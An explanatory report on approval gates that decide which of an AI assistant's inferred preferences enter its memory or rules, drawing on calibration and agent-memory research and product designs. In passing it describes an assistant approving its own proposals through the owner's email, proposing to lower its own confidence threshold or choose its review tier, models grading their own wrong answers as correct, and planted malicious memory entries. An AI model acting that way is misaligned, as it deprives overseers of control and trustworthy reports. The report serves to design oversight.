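Average confidence and accuracy are both 70.9 per cent, and the expected calibration error is only 3.2 percentage points. But the threshold L/(L + B) for an ordinary meeting was about 98 per cent, so only the inferences in the last row pass. At their stated confidence, one of those 100 inferences should be wrong, but 17 are. If the assistant acts on each of them once, the owner loses 1,534 minutes instead of gaining the 98 expected from the stated confidence.

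A model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and models to judge whether pieces of legal evidence were real or synthetic. GPT-5.1 was right 65 per cent of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but only 29 per cent of the time when it chose 7. It chose 7 about five times as often as 5. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting its answers would make the accepted answers less accurate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that look for invented content in text. On one type of error, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy stayed below 50 per cent at every confidence level from 55 to 95 per cent.

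Calibration also varies by task. *BAS* (2026) found almost no calibration error in large models on multiple-choice medical questions but severe overconfidence on harder material, so a buyer can learn little from a vendor's exam-question figures about a model's calibration on inferred preferences. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found that newer ones were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, so upgrading does not reliably help.

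Asking a model the same question repeatedly can fail to expose its confident errors. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured confidence by repeated sampling on a benchmark for inferring personal attributes, and about 60 to 65 per cent of two models' wrong answers scored above 0.9. Letting the model decline to answer works better, but it then answers fewer questions. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, put 532 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4.1-mini. When the model had to answer, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80 per cent on 21 per cent of the questions. When it could abstain, that share fell to 3 per cent, but it answered only 43 per cent of the questions.

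### What reported confidence measures

Many systems get a confidence figure by asking the model for one. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what such figures track. The model first answered a question. In a separate call, it rated how likely its answer was to be right, either on ten labelled steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. It then chose whether to commit the answer, which would go to a fictitious user, or abstain. Four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) took multiple-choice questions on general facts and on science and engineering. Four reasoning models took the same kinds of question and two harder sets.

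Kumaran scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Useless ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. In the models without reasoning, the ratings scored between 0.51 and 0.68 for correctness, but they were much better at predicting which answers the model would later commit. Across all models, tasks and rating formats, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. Kumaran also tested the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, after rescaling it on separate questions. In the models without reasoning, this measure scored 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and predicted commitment about equally well.

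A cut-off rule could explain the gap. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cut-off, its confidence will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that they shared with the option probabilities. In the models without reasoning, the remaining part of the labelled ratings still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This counts against the cut-off explanation, provided that the option probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about the answer. They capture it less well in reasoning models, where the ratings predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The gap appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and task.

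In Gemma 4, Kumaran also examined the internal activations just after the answer, before the model was given the choice to commit or abstain. A simple classifier trained on these activations predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran then took the difference between the average activations for high-rated and low-rated answers, removed the part related to option probabilities, and added the rest to the model's activations while it was making the choice. Shifting the activations towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while shifting them towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15 per cent of questions without any intervention. This suggests that information specific to the ratings can influence the choice, although a shift based on option probabilities also changed it.

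This makes a gate based on reported confidence partly circular. If the appointment assistant's 95 per cent mostly reflects its tendency to stick to its conclusion, a gate that passes everything above 95 per cent will pass much of what the assistant would have done anyway. The ratings did, however, predict correctness somewhat better than chance.

Expressions of confidence can also change what a model does without making it better at judging when it needs help. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on two question-answering tasks, for 18 experiments in all. At the end of the model's reasoning they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then reason further before answering by itself or calling a tool. In all 18 experiments, models called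 tools more often after the sentence expressing doubt than after the one expressing confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, two larger models tested separately, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

The changes were poorly targeted. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a changed decision as well targeted if the model switched to calling the tool on a problem it had failed alone, or to answering alone on one it had solved. In the median experiment, 42 per cent of changes met this test, and the median advantage over changing decisions at random was only 2 points. Without any inserted sentence, the models called the tool slightly more often on problems they failed than on those they solved, by a median of 5.6 points, so they had some information about their limits that the changes barely reflected.

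The experimenters wrote the sentences and never ran the tools, so the study measures the effect of confidence language, not the quality of a model's own doubts. It is still a warning to designers who plan to fix an overconfident assistant by telling it to be less sure, because the assistant may then ask the owner more questions without asking about the right meetings.

### How accurately models infer what people want

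Preferences have no answer key, unlike exam questions, so the best judge of an inferred preference is usually the person who holds it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) evaluates a system that reads a person's emails, writes statements about that person with a confidence from 1 to 10, and revises them as more emails arrive. Eighteen participants each supplied 200 emails and judged a sample of the statements. They rated 76 per cent as correct, and the system's confidence was, if anything, too low.

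This is the most encouraging result on inferred preferences, but the confidence scores did little to separate right statements from wrong ones. The system's Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.17, where zero is perfect. A system that gave every statement a confidence of 76 per cent, the share that were right, would score 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. Correcting the system's underconfidence might widen that gap. One participant also reported that the system drew a wholly wrong inference from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence.

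Results depend on whether the conversations are real. *IP-Dialog* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred users' attributes from synthetic dialogues better than human annotators did. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) also used real chat histories, and annotators found problems with an additional 22 per cent of the attributes from the real histories. Annotators accepted 58 per cent of the attributes in one sample of 250.

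Overgeneralisation accounted for 54 per cent of the doubtful cases. For example, a model concluded from one translation request that the user "is learning French". The appointment assistant overgeneralises in the same way when it applies "Thursday or Friday, either works" to all appointments. In another 16 per cent, the model mistook the content of a task, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter, for a fact about the user. These rates are rough because the annotators were not the users and agreed with one another only modestly.

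Most of the memories that products store are less speculative. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used a language model to compare real ChatGPT memory entries with the users' messages. The model rated 77 per cent of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported.

A correct inference about a user may still be a poor guide to what the user wants done with it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a language model with access to users' memories correctly predicted which replies they preferred only 59.6 per cent of the time, close to the rate it would have achieved by always guessing the more common answer. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences about themselves. The users were more curious than distressed, but some wanted to restrict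 the use of inferences they considered accurate, which even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would not have identified.

### How a promoted inference comes to look right

A wrong inference can remain in an agent's memory even as evidence against it arrives. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that had recorded in memory that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty, yet the claim remained through several updates, including one that corrected another error in the same note.

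Promoting an inference can also prevent contrary evidence from appearing. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-reinforcing error. In its example, an agent gets several timeouts from an online service, stores the conclusion that the service has failed, and stops using it. If the fault was temporary, the agent is unlikely to find out because it no longer tries the service.

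If the appointment assistant treats the owner's silence as agreement, its confidence can climb quickly. Suppose the assistant starts 95 per cent sure that the owner doesn't mind its moves (odds of 19 to 1), and assumes that an owner who minds would complain about half of them. Each silent move then doubles the odds. After ten, the assistant is 99.995 per cent sure, above even the 99.98 per cent threshold for the hospital appointment. But if an owner who minds would complain about only one move in ten, ten silent moves justify only 98.2 per cent confidence, and if the owner never notices the moves, silence justifies no increase.

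Liao and colleagues address this by storing several competing conclusions, each with its own probability and none above 99 per cent. Supporting evidence of strength Δ raises a probability p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ). This keeps the alternatives visible, so the agent has a reason to test them. But the formula treats each piece of evidence as independent. Ten silences from the owner, each with a strength of 0.3, would raise a conclusion's probability from 50 to 98.6 per cent even if the owner had noticed none of the moves.

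*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent that acts on a wrong rule can infer the same rule again from the record of its actions. The calendar assistant could therefore lose its rule and then infer it again from fifty meetings it had moved itself.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. Agents that stored only records of past tasks beat agents that stored only inferred rules in seven of the nine combinations. Their own design, which works out guidance for each task and then discards it, beat stored rules in all nine. These results are a good argument for keeping inferences temporary, although their evidence that old errors reappear in new rules is only correlational. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) adds that errors can also carry over through the user, whose next question may build on the last wrong answer.

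Having the model grade its own memories does not stop wrong memories from leading to more errors. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found that three models marked between 31 and 54 per cent of their own wrong answers as correct. They modelled the agent's error rate as e₀ + κp, where e₀ is the error rate with a clean memory, p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and κ measures how strongly those wrong memories mislead the agent. They measured κ at about 0.38 on a task of writing database queries.

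Suppose e₀ is 30 per cent, and the model accepts 40 per cent of its wrong answers and 90 per cent of its right ones into trusted memory. Without feedback, 16 per cent of trusted memories would be wrong. With feedback at κ = 0.38, that share rises to about 21.5 per cent and then levels off. In the database test, an agent with self-graded memory still did slightly better than one without memory, at 54.0 against 52.4 per cent.

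### Recalibration and ranking

The case for using confidence is strongest when people record which past inferences proved right, because a designer can then replace the model's stated confidence with the observed accuracy. In the invented table, 99 per cent becomes 83, and the last row no longer passes. Training can also bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut the calibration error of a small Llama model on one question set from 0.459 to 0.085. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 85 to 29 per cent, while accuracy stayed the same.

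Outcomes are harder to get for preferences. To be 95 per cent sure that at least 98 per cent of the inferences above a threshold are right, a tester needs about 149 checked cases with no errors, and a single owner will rarely supply that many. A vendor could pool cases across users, but the average may be wrong for a particular owner. The cases also have to come from people who answered a question, because counting silence after a promotion as agreement would bring back the self-confirming evidence.

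Asadolahi and colleagues point out that recalibration gives two inferences with the same score the same new score, so it cannot separate a right one from a wrong one. Separating them takes further evidence, which another model's opinion may not provide. In the researchers' memory bank, the correlation between stored scores and the truth was 0.22. Regrading by other models raised it to 0.32 at best, and when three such judges all agreed, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

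Confidence can still help decide which candidates a person should examine first. This requires only that right inferences tend to score higher than wrong ones, and examining candidates in the wrong order does much less harm than promoting a wrong inference. At an AUROC of 0.65, a right inference outranks a wrong one about two times in three.

Scores built on human verdicts can catch more problems than a model's own judgement. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on their annotators' decisions. It caught 93 per cent of problematic attributes, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.4 working from the annotators' instructions. The published figures imply false rejection rates of about 35 per cent for the classifier and 22 per cent for GPT-5.4, so the classifier is too strict to make the final decision. Zhang and colleagues instead used it to send doubtful attributes back for revision,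 and in the sample of 250, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58 to more than 90 per cent.

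## How approval gates are built

In a well-built gate, a person decides which of the model's candidate inferences take effect, and ordinary code enforces that decision by controlling what enters the memory, prompt or rule set that shapes the model's later behaviour. Confidence scores can usefully rank the candidates, but they must not determine which ones take effect. A candidate goes through eight steps. The system captures it with its provenance, stages it, runs automatic checks, presents it to an approver, records the decision, commits the approved version under a version number, monitors the effects, and finally lets it expire or rolls it back.

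The promotion gate that Chen and colleagues describe first removes every candidate that fails a requirement on provenance, scope, authority, privacy, budget or rollback, and only then ranks the rest by usefulness. If ranking came first, the pressure to overlook a missing permission would be greatest for the highest-scoring candidates.

### Capture and staging

When the system records a conclusion, it also saves the messages behind it, who sent each one, which model drew the conclusion, and whether a person stated it or the model inferred it. Without this record, an approver can't check the conclusion, and nobody can later find everything that came from a bad source.

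Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, a proposed common format for agent memory, tested how much recording each entry's source helps with removing malicious entries. The test planted 30 malicious entries in an agent's memory and compared seven ways of removing them. The score combined how much of the malicious content was removed, how much useful memory survived and whether the malicious content came back, so doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Removing entries from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64, while a set of detectors that examined the text scored 0.036. The source record failed when a malicious instruction was inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source. Munirathinam built both the format and the benchmark.

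The record has to point to something that happened. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of programming agents that update themselves, reports an experiment in which failures that never occurred led to lasting rules in 15 of 60 runs. Provenance can also show that several pieces of evidence share a source. Chen and colleagues cite a small experiment with 30 task records and three contributions from an attacker. A gate that required diverse sources blocked all 25 candidates that rested on a single cluster, while all 25 got through without the gate. For the appointment assistant, twenty relaxed messages to the same easy-going colleague would be one cluster.

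An approval gate keeps a staged candidate where the model can't read it. Memorywire marks pending memories and excludes them from every search until a reviewer commits them. *Auto Memory*, an experimental feature of Google's command-line assistant Gemini CLI, keeps its drafts in an inbox that no session loads automatically. If the staging area is just another memory file that the model reads, a candidate can affect the model's behaviour before anyone approves it.

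Staging also gives the system time to gather more evidence. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, updates made mid-task rest on incomplete evidence that is closely tied to the task, so they should be limited to narrow, reversible changes. Auto Memory reads only sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages, and by default it drafts nothing unless the evidence is strong.

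### Automatic checks

Automatic checks run before human review because they cost less. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Google Cloud that uses rules to correct an agent's output without changing the agent. In its working example, the agent processes invoices. An expert looks at a case and says in ordinary language what should have happened, and a language model drafts a rule. Ordinary code then checks that the rule has a valid format and matches the case that prompted it, and finds any other cases in a sample that it would also match. The model broadens a rule that misses its original case and narrows one that matches other cases by accident, for example by limiting it to one vendor or a range of amounts. If the rule still matches other cases after three attempts, it goes to the expert with a warning.

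Code can test a rule against past cases without asking a model if the rule has exact conditions, such as "the amount is above 500". Testing a note such as "the owner is relaxed about rescheduling" requires rerunning the assistant on old tasks. Designers therefore gain a lot by requiring candidate rules to have exact conditions, such as "internal meetings of up to an hour with no outside guests". These tests show where a correction would apply, but not whether it is right.

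For checks that measure performance, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends separate sets of tasks for writing an update, choosing between updates and reporting the final result, because an update can work on the tasks used to write it and fail on others. It also recommends counting newly solved and newly broken cases separately. An update that fixes 12 cases in 100 and breaks 8 has the same average gain as one that fixes 4 and breaks none, but an approver would want to know which one they are approving.

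### What the approver sees

A proposal should contain five things. The table gives them for a narrow version of the appointment rule.

| Item | In the appointment case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change in behaviour | Now: asks before every move. Afterwards: moves internal meetings of up to an hour and reports each move the same day | The approver agrees with a description ("you are flexible") and gets a new behaviour |
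| Sources | Fourteen dated messages, with the step from them to the rule marked as the model's inference | The approver can't tell their own words from the model's reading of them |
| Scope | This owner's internal meetings, until 31 March | A yes to team meetings also covers the hospital |
| Counterexamples | The lunch whose move annoyed the owner, and two meetings the rule would have moved that the owner chose to keep | A risky proposal looks the same as a safe one |
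| Way to undo it | One switch turns the rule off; meetings already moved stay moved, and a list shows them | The approver takes a partly irreversible step for a reversible one |

Counterexamples need a separate search because the messages that produced an inference mostly support it. Counterexamples also provide the warning that the warehouse operator in Tong's example never got.

Memorywire standardises the message sent to reviewers. The message includes the operation (write, delete or merge), the agent, the original request and the difference from the current state of the memory, and the agent may add its reasoning. The request can include a source, a confidence and an expiry date. The reviewer's reply contains the decision, the reviewer's identity, the time and, optionally, a reason. The format partly covers sources and scope, but has no field for counterexamples or for how to undo the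 change.

The gate shows the approver the difference between two versions of a memory. "Adds one line" is exact and easy to read, but the approver needs to know what the assistant will do after reading that line. A gate could estimate this by replaying past scheduling clashes with and without the new line and listing the meetings the assistant handles differently.

### The decision

The party that proposes a change should not also approve it. In *Argus* (2026), a system for running AI agents on long tasks, an engineer or scientist agent produces a memory or skill and a reviewer agent commits it, although some policies let the engineer review its own work. The results of Asadolahi and colleagues count against self-review, and against relying on a second model that doesn't look up outside evidence.

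Approval also has to come through a channel that the agent can't use. If the appointment assistant can send email from the owner's account and the gate accepts approvals by email, the assistant can approve its own proposals.

An approver needs more choices than yes and no. Often the best choice is to approve a change with a narrower scope. Auto Memory offers a simple version of this by letting the user choose whether a new skill applies in one workspace or everywhere. The gate also needs to record refusals. *WikiSkill* (2026), which develops skills from an agent's experience, logs each proposed change, its test score and whether the system accepted it, so that the agent can avoid proposing the same failed change again. In a gate with a human approver, such a log also prevents a bad idea from getting through by being proposed repeatedly. If an approver catches 80 per cent of bad candidates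 and the same bad idea returns five times in new words, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting through at least once, assuming each review is independent.

Approvers leave some proposals unanswered. AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* suggests that low-risk changes can go through automatically after a timeout and that riskier ones should go to a backup approver. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) treats an unanswered prompt as a refusal. Refusal is the safer default for promotions, because a candidate that is still waiting remains display-only, while a rule approved by timeout applies to every later case without anyone having read it.

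If the candidate changes after approval, it needs fresh approval. Otherwise an agent could get a harmless version approved and commit another. A gate can enforce this by storing a hash of what the approver saw and committing only text with the same hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when any character of the text changes. Metere applies the idea to skills. Passing the tests verifies only the exact version tested, and once the agent has loaded a skill, it stays frozen for the session. If the agent tries to edit it, a person has to decide whether to allow the edit, and even an approved edit creates a new skill that needs verification before the next session. In Agent Gym, a rule revised at the expert's request goes through the automatic checks again.

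A proposal can also become outdated before it is applied. If the owner has edited the assistant's instructions since the assistant drafted the proposal, applying the approved changes may produce a text that nobody has read. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* says that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, checks for such edits to its memory file. Just before replacing the file, the system compares it with the version it started from, and abandons the rewrite if anyone has changed it. If a rule depends on the model's confidence, switching to a new model also calls for fresh approval.

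### Commitment, monitoring and withdrawal

Recording each change under a version number lets people look up what was running on a given day and return to it. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support agent that keeps only what enters through a versioned and evaluated file from one session to the next. New prompts and search settings must pass regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. They then reach users in stages, and the system returns to the previous version if its safety limits are breached. The team tries new patterns first in new, low-traffic workflows, where a mistake affects few people.

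A version number doesn't show that a version caused a problem. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that conditions around the system change at the same time, so finding the cause requires swapping one module while keeping everything else the same. The appointment assistant could do this by applying its new rule to a random half of the eligible clashes and asking about the rest. Asking would also bring in objections that people stop raising once the assistant moves meetings without asking. Without such monitoring, a bad rule stays in use until someone happens to notice it.

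Promoted rules should expire by default, because the circumstances that justified them change and few people go back to check. OpenClaw's "standing intents", reminders that fire when a topic comes up, lapse after 90 days or three uses unless the user sets other limits. Agent Gym lets an expert switch a rule off without deleting it, but has no automatic expiry and keeps no record of how each rule performs. Omran and colleagues list both missing features as future work.

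The simplest way to roll back a change is to restore an old copy, and Agent Gym saves its entire rule base before each change for this purpose. But restoring the copy also discards every good change made since, and it doesn't remove anything the system built elsewhere from the bad change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends recording which updates were derived from which, so that people can trace what came from a bad one.

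The "forget" command described in OpenClaw's *Memory* removes tracked entries that came from chosen conversations and stops the system from learning from those conversations again. It removes an entry entirely, even if the entry also draws on other conversations. It doesn't remove the original transcripts or paraphrases that the system didn't track. AWS recommends testing rollback every quarter, because a company may otherwise discover during an incident that rollback doesn't work.

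### Changes to the gate

The confidence threshold, the list of approvers and the rules about what needs approval all affect what the system does later. A proposal to change any of them is therefore a promotion and should go through the gate at its strictest level. Otherwise, the easiest way to get past the gate is to change it. For example, an assistant that needs 99 per cent confidence to move a meeting but has only 95 could propose lowering the threshold to 95 as a small configuration change.

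In Agent Gym, an expert may approve rules for particular kinds of case, but several people must approve changes to the "constitution", the documents that define the business rules. Metere proposes locking the trust settings before the agent reads anything from outside, and allowing no switch, setting or operator override that disables approval.

Memorywire shows how a gate can weaken without anyone proposing it. Its reference interface has an optional feature that learns which kinds of change a reviewer always approves, and approves them automatically after a set number of consistent decisions. Suppose that number is ten and a certain kind of change is always bad. A reviewer who catches 14 per cent of bad changes would approve ten in a row with a probability of 0.86^10, or about 22 per cent, and the system would then stop asking about that kind of change. The interface logs every automatic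 decision, but the switch to automatic approval is the most consequential one, so the system should ask the reviewer before making it.

A gate that nobody can bypass may block an urgent change while the approvers are asleep, and AWS warns that people get around heavy approval processes in emergencies. One answer is to let an operator return any promoted rule to display-only immediately, but require full approval to promote it again. Rules that restrain the system need an exception, because withdrawing a rule such as "never move medical appointments" gives the assistant more freedom.

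### Promotion by score in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a gate without a person in it. Every night at three, by default, a background process gathers notes from recent conversations, scores them and writes the best into MEMORY.md, a file that the agent normally reads at the start of each session. The score is a weighted sum of six signals. For a note about the owner's attitude to rescheduling, it might look like this:

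| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Example value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the note matched the searches that found it | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Frequency | How many short-term signals it has gathered | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Query diversity | How many different searches turned it up | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| Recency | How fresh it is | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.150 |
| Consolidation | Whether it recurs over several days | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
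| Conceptual richness | How densely it is tagged with concepts | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.807 |

The default threshold is 0.75, so this note passes if the system has also recalled it at least three times in at least three different searches. With the default half-life of 14 days, the note would fail after two weeks from age alone, because its recency value would fall to 0.5 and its total to 0.732.

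None of the six signals measures whether the note is true. The assistant looks the note up whenever two meetings clash, so its score could be the same even if the owner hates having meetings moved. OpenClaw's documentation presents the reliance on recall as a strength, because a memory advances by staying useful rather than by sounding confident. That is a fair reason to ignore stated confidence, which reveals little. But frequent searches show only that the assistant often looks for an answer to a question, and it can retrieve a wrong note as often as a correct one.

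A separate filter screens notes by origin. OpenClaw labels each note as typed by the owner, derived by the agent from the owner's words, untrusted (for instance, from a web page), or system text. The label is stored in a database column that the note's text can't alter. The filter drops untrusted and system notes, whatever their score, before they reach the model that edits the memory file. If the agent reads a web page while answering, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted until the user's next message.

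This is a sound defence against planted memories, but the documentation lists gaps. Only tools that declare their results as coming from the network trigger the untrusted label, and OpenClaw's *Provenance* notes that a tool with the necessary access can still write to the memory files directly. The filter also lets through anything the agent derived from the owner's own words, such as the appointment conclusion. The architecture page lists a file of user preferences that the nightly process may write, where entries must be commands that begin with words such as "Always" or "Prefer", so any inference recorded there becomes an instruction.

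Another check rejects the model's rewrite of the memory file if it would drop more than a quarter of the existing entries. The system then still tries to add the new entries to the end of the file, so the check protects old memories better than it screens new ones.

People can follow all this in a diary, DREAMS.md, which summarises what the process added, merged and replaced. The system never loads the diary into the agent's context in ordinary sessions and never promotes anything from it. The owner reads about a promotion there after it has happened. They can run a command to preview candidates and see why one would pass, but the nightly run goes ahead whether or not they do. OpenClaw originally shipped dreaming as opt-in and later turned it on by default.

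### Whether a person decides by default

Anthropic uses the same name, dreaming, for a similar process in Managed Agents, its service for companies that build agents on its Claude models. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that developers can let dreaming update an agent's memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect. *Dreams* describes the process, which is in research preview. The process reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store without modifying the old one. The developer then attaches the new store to future sessions or discards it.

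Staging and the first rollback take almost no extra work if the old store is kept intact. The weakness is that a rebuilt store can contain hundreds of merged, replaced and newly inferred entries, and a reviewer who accepts it accepts every entry they don't find and edit by hand. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a log shows which agent and session each memory came from, and a company can make a shared store read-only while leaving each user's store open to changes. These permissions limit how far a bad entry can spread.

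Auto Memory splits the approval decision into smaller ones by showing each memory edit as a diff and each new skill in full. The agent may write a user's explicit instruction straight into memory, but anything the background process infers has to wait in the inbox for approval. This distinction is right, but the agent itself judges what counts as an explicit instruction, so a misreading can still enter memory without approval.

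| Design | What it promotes | Does a person decide? | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Notes, into a file the agent reads in each session | Not by default | A diary, afterwards |
| Managed Agents | A rebuilt memory store | If the developer chooses review | The whole new store |
| Auto Memory | Memory edits and skills | Always, once a user turns the feature on | Each edit or skill separately |
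| Memorywire | Writes, deletions and merges | Only if the request or a policy asks for it | The difference from the current memory |
| Agent Gym | Correction rules | Always | The rule and the other cases it would affect |
| Metere's skills | Skills with declared powers | Before a skill gains more freedom | The skill's content and the powers it claims |

### Risk tiers and the cost of asking

Sending every proposal to a person leaves the approver less time for each one, so it isn't necessarily the safest policy. Suppose a company's agents produce 200 proposals a week and its approver has 100 minutes to review them, or 30 seconds each. If automatic checks settle 190 of them, the approver can spend ten minutes on each of the other ten, which is enough to read the sources and think about exceptions.

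AWS sorts changes into three tiers according to the approval they need. Tier 1 covers small edits to a prompt's wording or to logging, which need only automated validation. Tier 2 covers new tool integrations, structural changes to prompts and adjustments to model settings, which a colleague must also review. Tier 3 covers greater autonomy, new categories of tool, a change of model and any change to the guardrails, which need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. In Tiers 2 and 3, a change must pass the automated tests before anyone reviews it.

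The gate formula gives a rough idea of where the lowest tier should end. With the appointment figures and the approver who catches 80 per cent of bad candidates, a review is better than automatic promotion only if a bad candidate does more than about 14 minutes of damage, because otherwise the review takes more time than it saves.

The difficulty is deciding which tier a change belongs to. Adding "move appointments without asking" to a prompt changes only a few words but greatly increases the system's autonomy. AWS limits Tier 1 to edits that can't materially alter behaviour, so somebody has to know a change's effect before choosing how carefully to examine it. If the model proposing a change also picks its tier, it controls whether a person reviews the change. Code can assign tiers more safely by checking which tools and permissions a change touches and sending anything it can't classify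 to the top tier. Many minor edits can also add up to a major one. A gate can detect this by comparing each candidate with the last version a person approved, instead of the version just before it.

Metere's proposal reduces the number of questions in another way, by tying them to a skill's level of verification, of which there are four. While an unverified skill is in use, a person must approve every irreversible act, such as sending a message or making a payment. A "declared" skill has been examined by a trusted signer and may perform the acts listed in its declaration without a prompt. A "tested" skill has also passed trials in which several agents try to cause damage, and a "formal" one would come with a machine-checked proof, which Metere calls aspirational. An ordinary signature gives a skill no extra freedom, because it shows who endorsed the skill, not whether the skill does what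 it claims. Metere argues for fixed levels because a sliding trust score would let an agent gradually raise its score through persuasion.

Metere justifies this by arguing that people who have to approve every irreversible act end up approving everything, but the paper doesn't measure whether they do. If the argument is right, one careful examination of a skill is worth more than hundreds of prompts, but everything then depends on that examination. If a signer hurriedly clears a skill that can make payments, every payment within the skill's declared limits goes through without a prompt.

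## Experiments with automatic tests of proposed changes

Before a person reads a proposed change, a test can measure whether the change improves the tasks it is meant for, whether it harms tasks the system already does well, and whether it takes effect where it shouldn't. For the appointment rule, a tester would replay past clashes between internal meetings, then ordinary calendar work such as adding reminders, then cases that only look like clashes, such as a double booking the owner made on purpose.

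Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first studied an agent without such tests, which summarised each completed task as a free-form lesson and added it to its memory. Many lessons helped on related tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors accumulated even when the agent kept only lessons that improved performance on the task they came from, which suggests that rerunning that task is a poor test of a lesson.

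### Writing a lesson so that it can fail

Tang and colleagues' gate, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), requires every lesson to have four parts: a precondition that defines when it applies, the change in behaviour, the expected effect, and a verifier, usually a program that checks the result. In one example, the precondition is that a user asks for a round-trip flight and gives the origin, destination and dates. The change is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search that contains both dates, and the verifier inspects the booking database.

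The gate applies the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on the same tasks. The verifier scores each run from 0 to 1, and Δ(x) is the change in score on task x. By default there are 8 tasks the lesson should help with, 16 chosen to make it fail, and 16 the agent already solves. The gate computes three statistics:

- G, the average of Δ(x) over the tasks it should help with
- P, the share of the tasks chosen to make it fail on which the score drops or the expected effect is missing
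- D, the average of max(0, −Δ(x)) over the tasks already solved

It commits the lesson only if G is at least 0.03, P is at most 0.05 and D is at most 0.01. D counts only losses, so an improvement on one old task can't offset a loss on another. With 16 tasks, a single failure makes P 0.0625, so a lesson has to pass them all.

The tasks meant to make a lesson fail are at the edge of its precondition or just outside it, or they resemble the tasks the lesson is meant for but need different behaviour. Some are tasks that were completed successfully earlier. With about eight tests per lesson, choosing tests this way exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as choosing them at random.

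If a lesson helps but fails some tests, the gate may narrow its precondition once and test it again. One lesson told the agent to edit an existing calendar event instead of creating a new one:

| Version | When it applies | Gain (G) | Failures | Damage to old tasks (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Any request that mentions "reschedule" | 10.4% | 3 of 16 | 2.7% |
| Narrowed | The user asks to change an event's time, and exactly one event matches | 7.6% | 0 of 16 | 0.8% |

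The first version also took effect when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder. The narrower version kept nearly three quarters of the gain. Another lesson told the agent to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It made some tasks faster but failed 5 of 16 tests. Narrowing couldn't fix it, because no simple precondition separated the cases where it helped from the cases where it did harm.

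In one run, the gate committed 104 of 380 candidates. It rejected another 101 that had passed the threshold for gain, so a gate that measured only improvement would have accepted them. These candidates had failed an average of 23 per cent of the tests meant to expose flaws.

With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, FGSE completed 39.8 per cent of tasks on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and 78.8 per cent on AppWorld, which uses simulated apps. ACE, a method that revises a stored playbook after each task, reached 26.4 and 68.2 per cent with the same model. The lead on WebArena is only 3.1 points over the best competing method, which used GPT-4o. To find out which parts of the gate mattered, Tang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time:

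| Gate | WebArena tasks completed | Failures on tasks chosen to expose them | Committed lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
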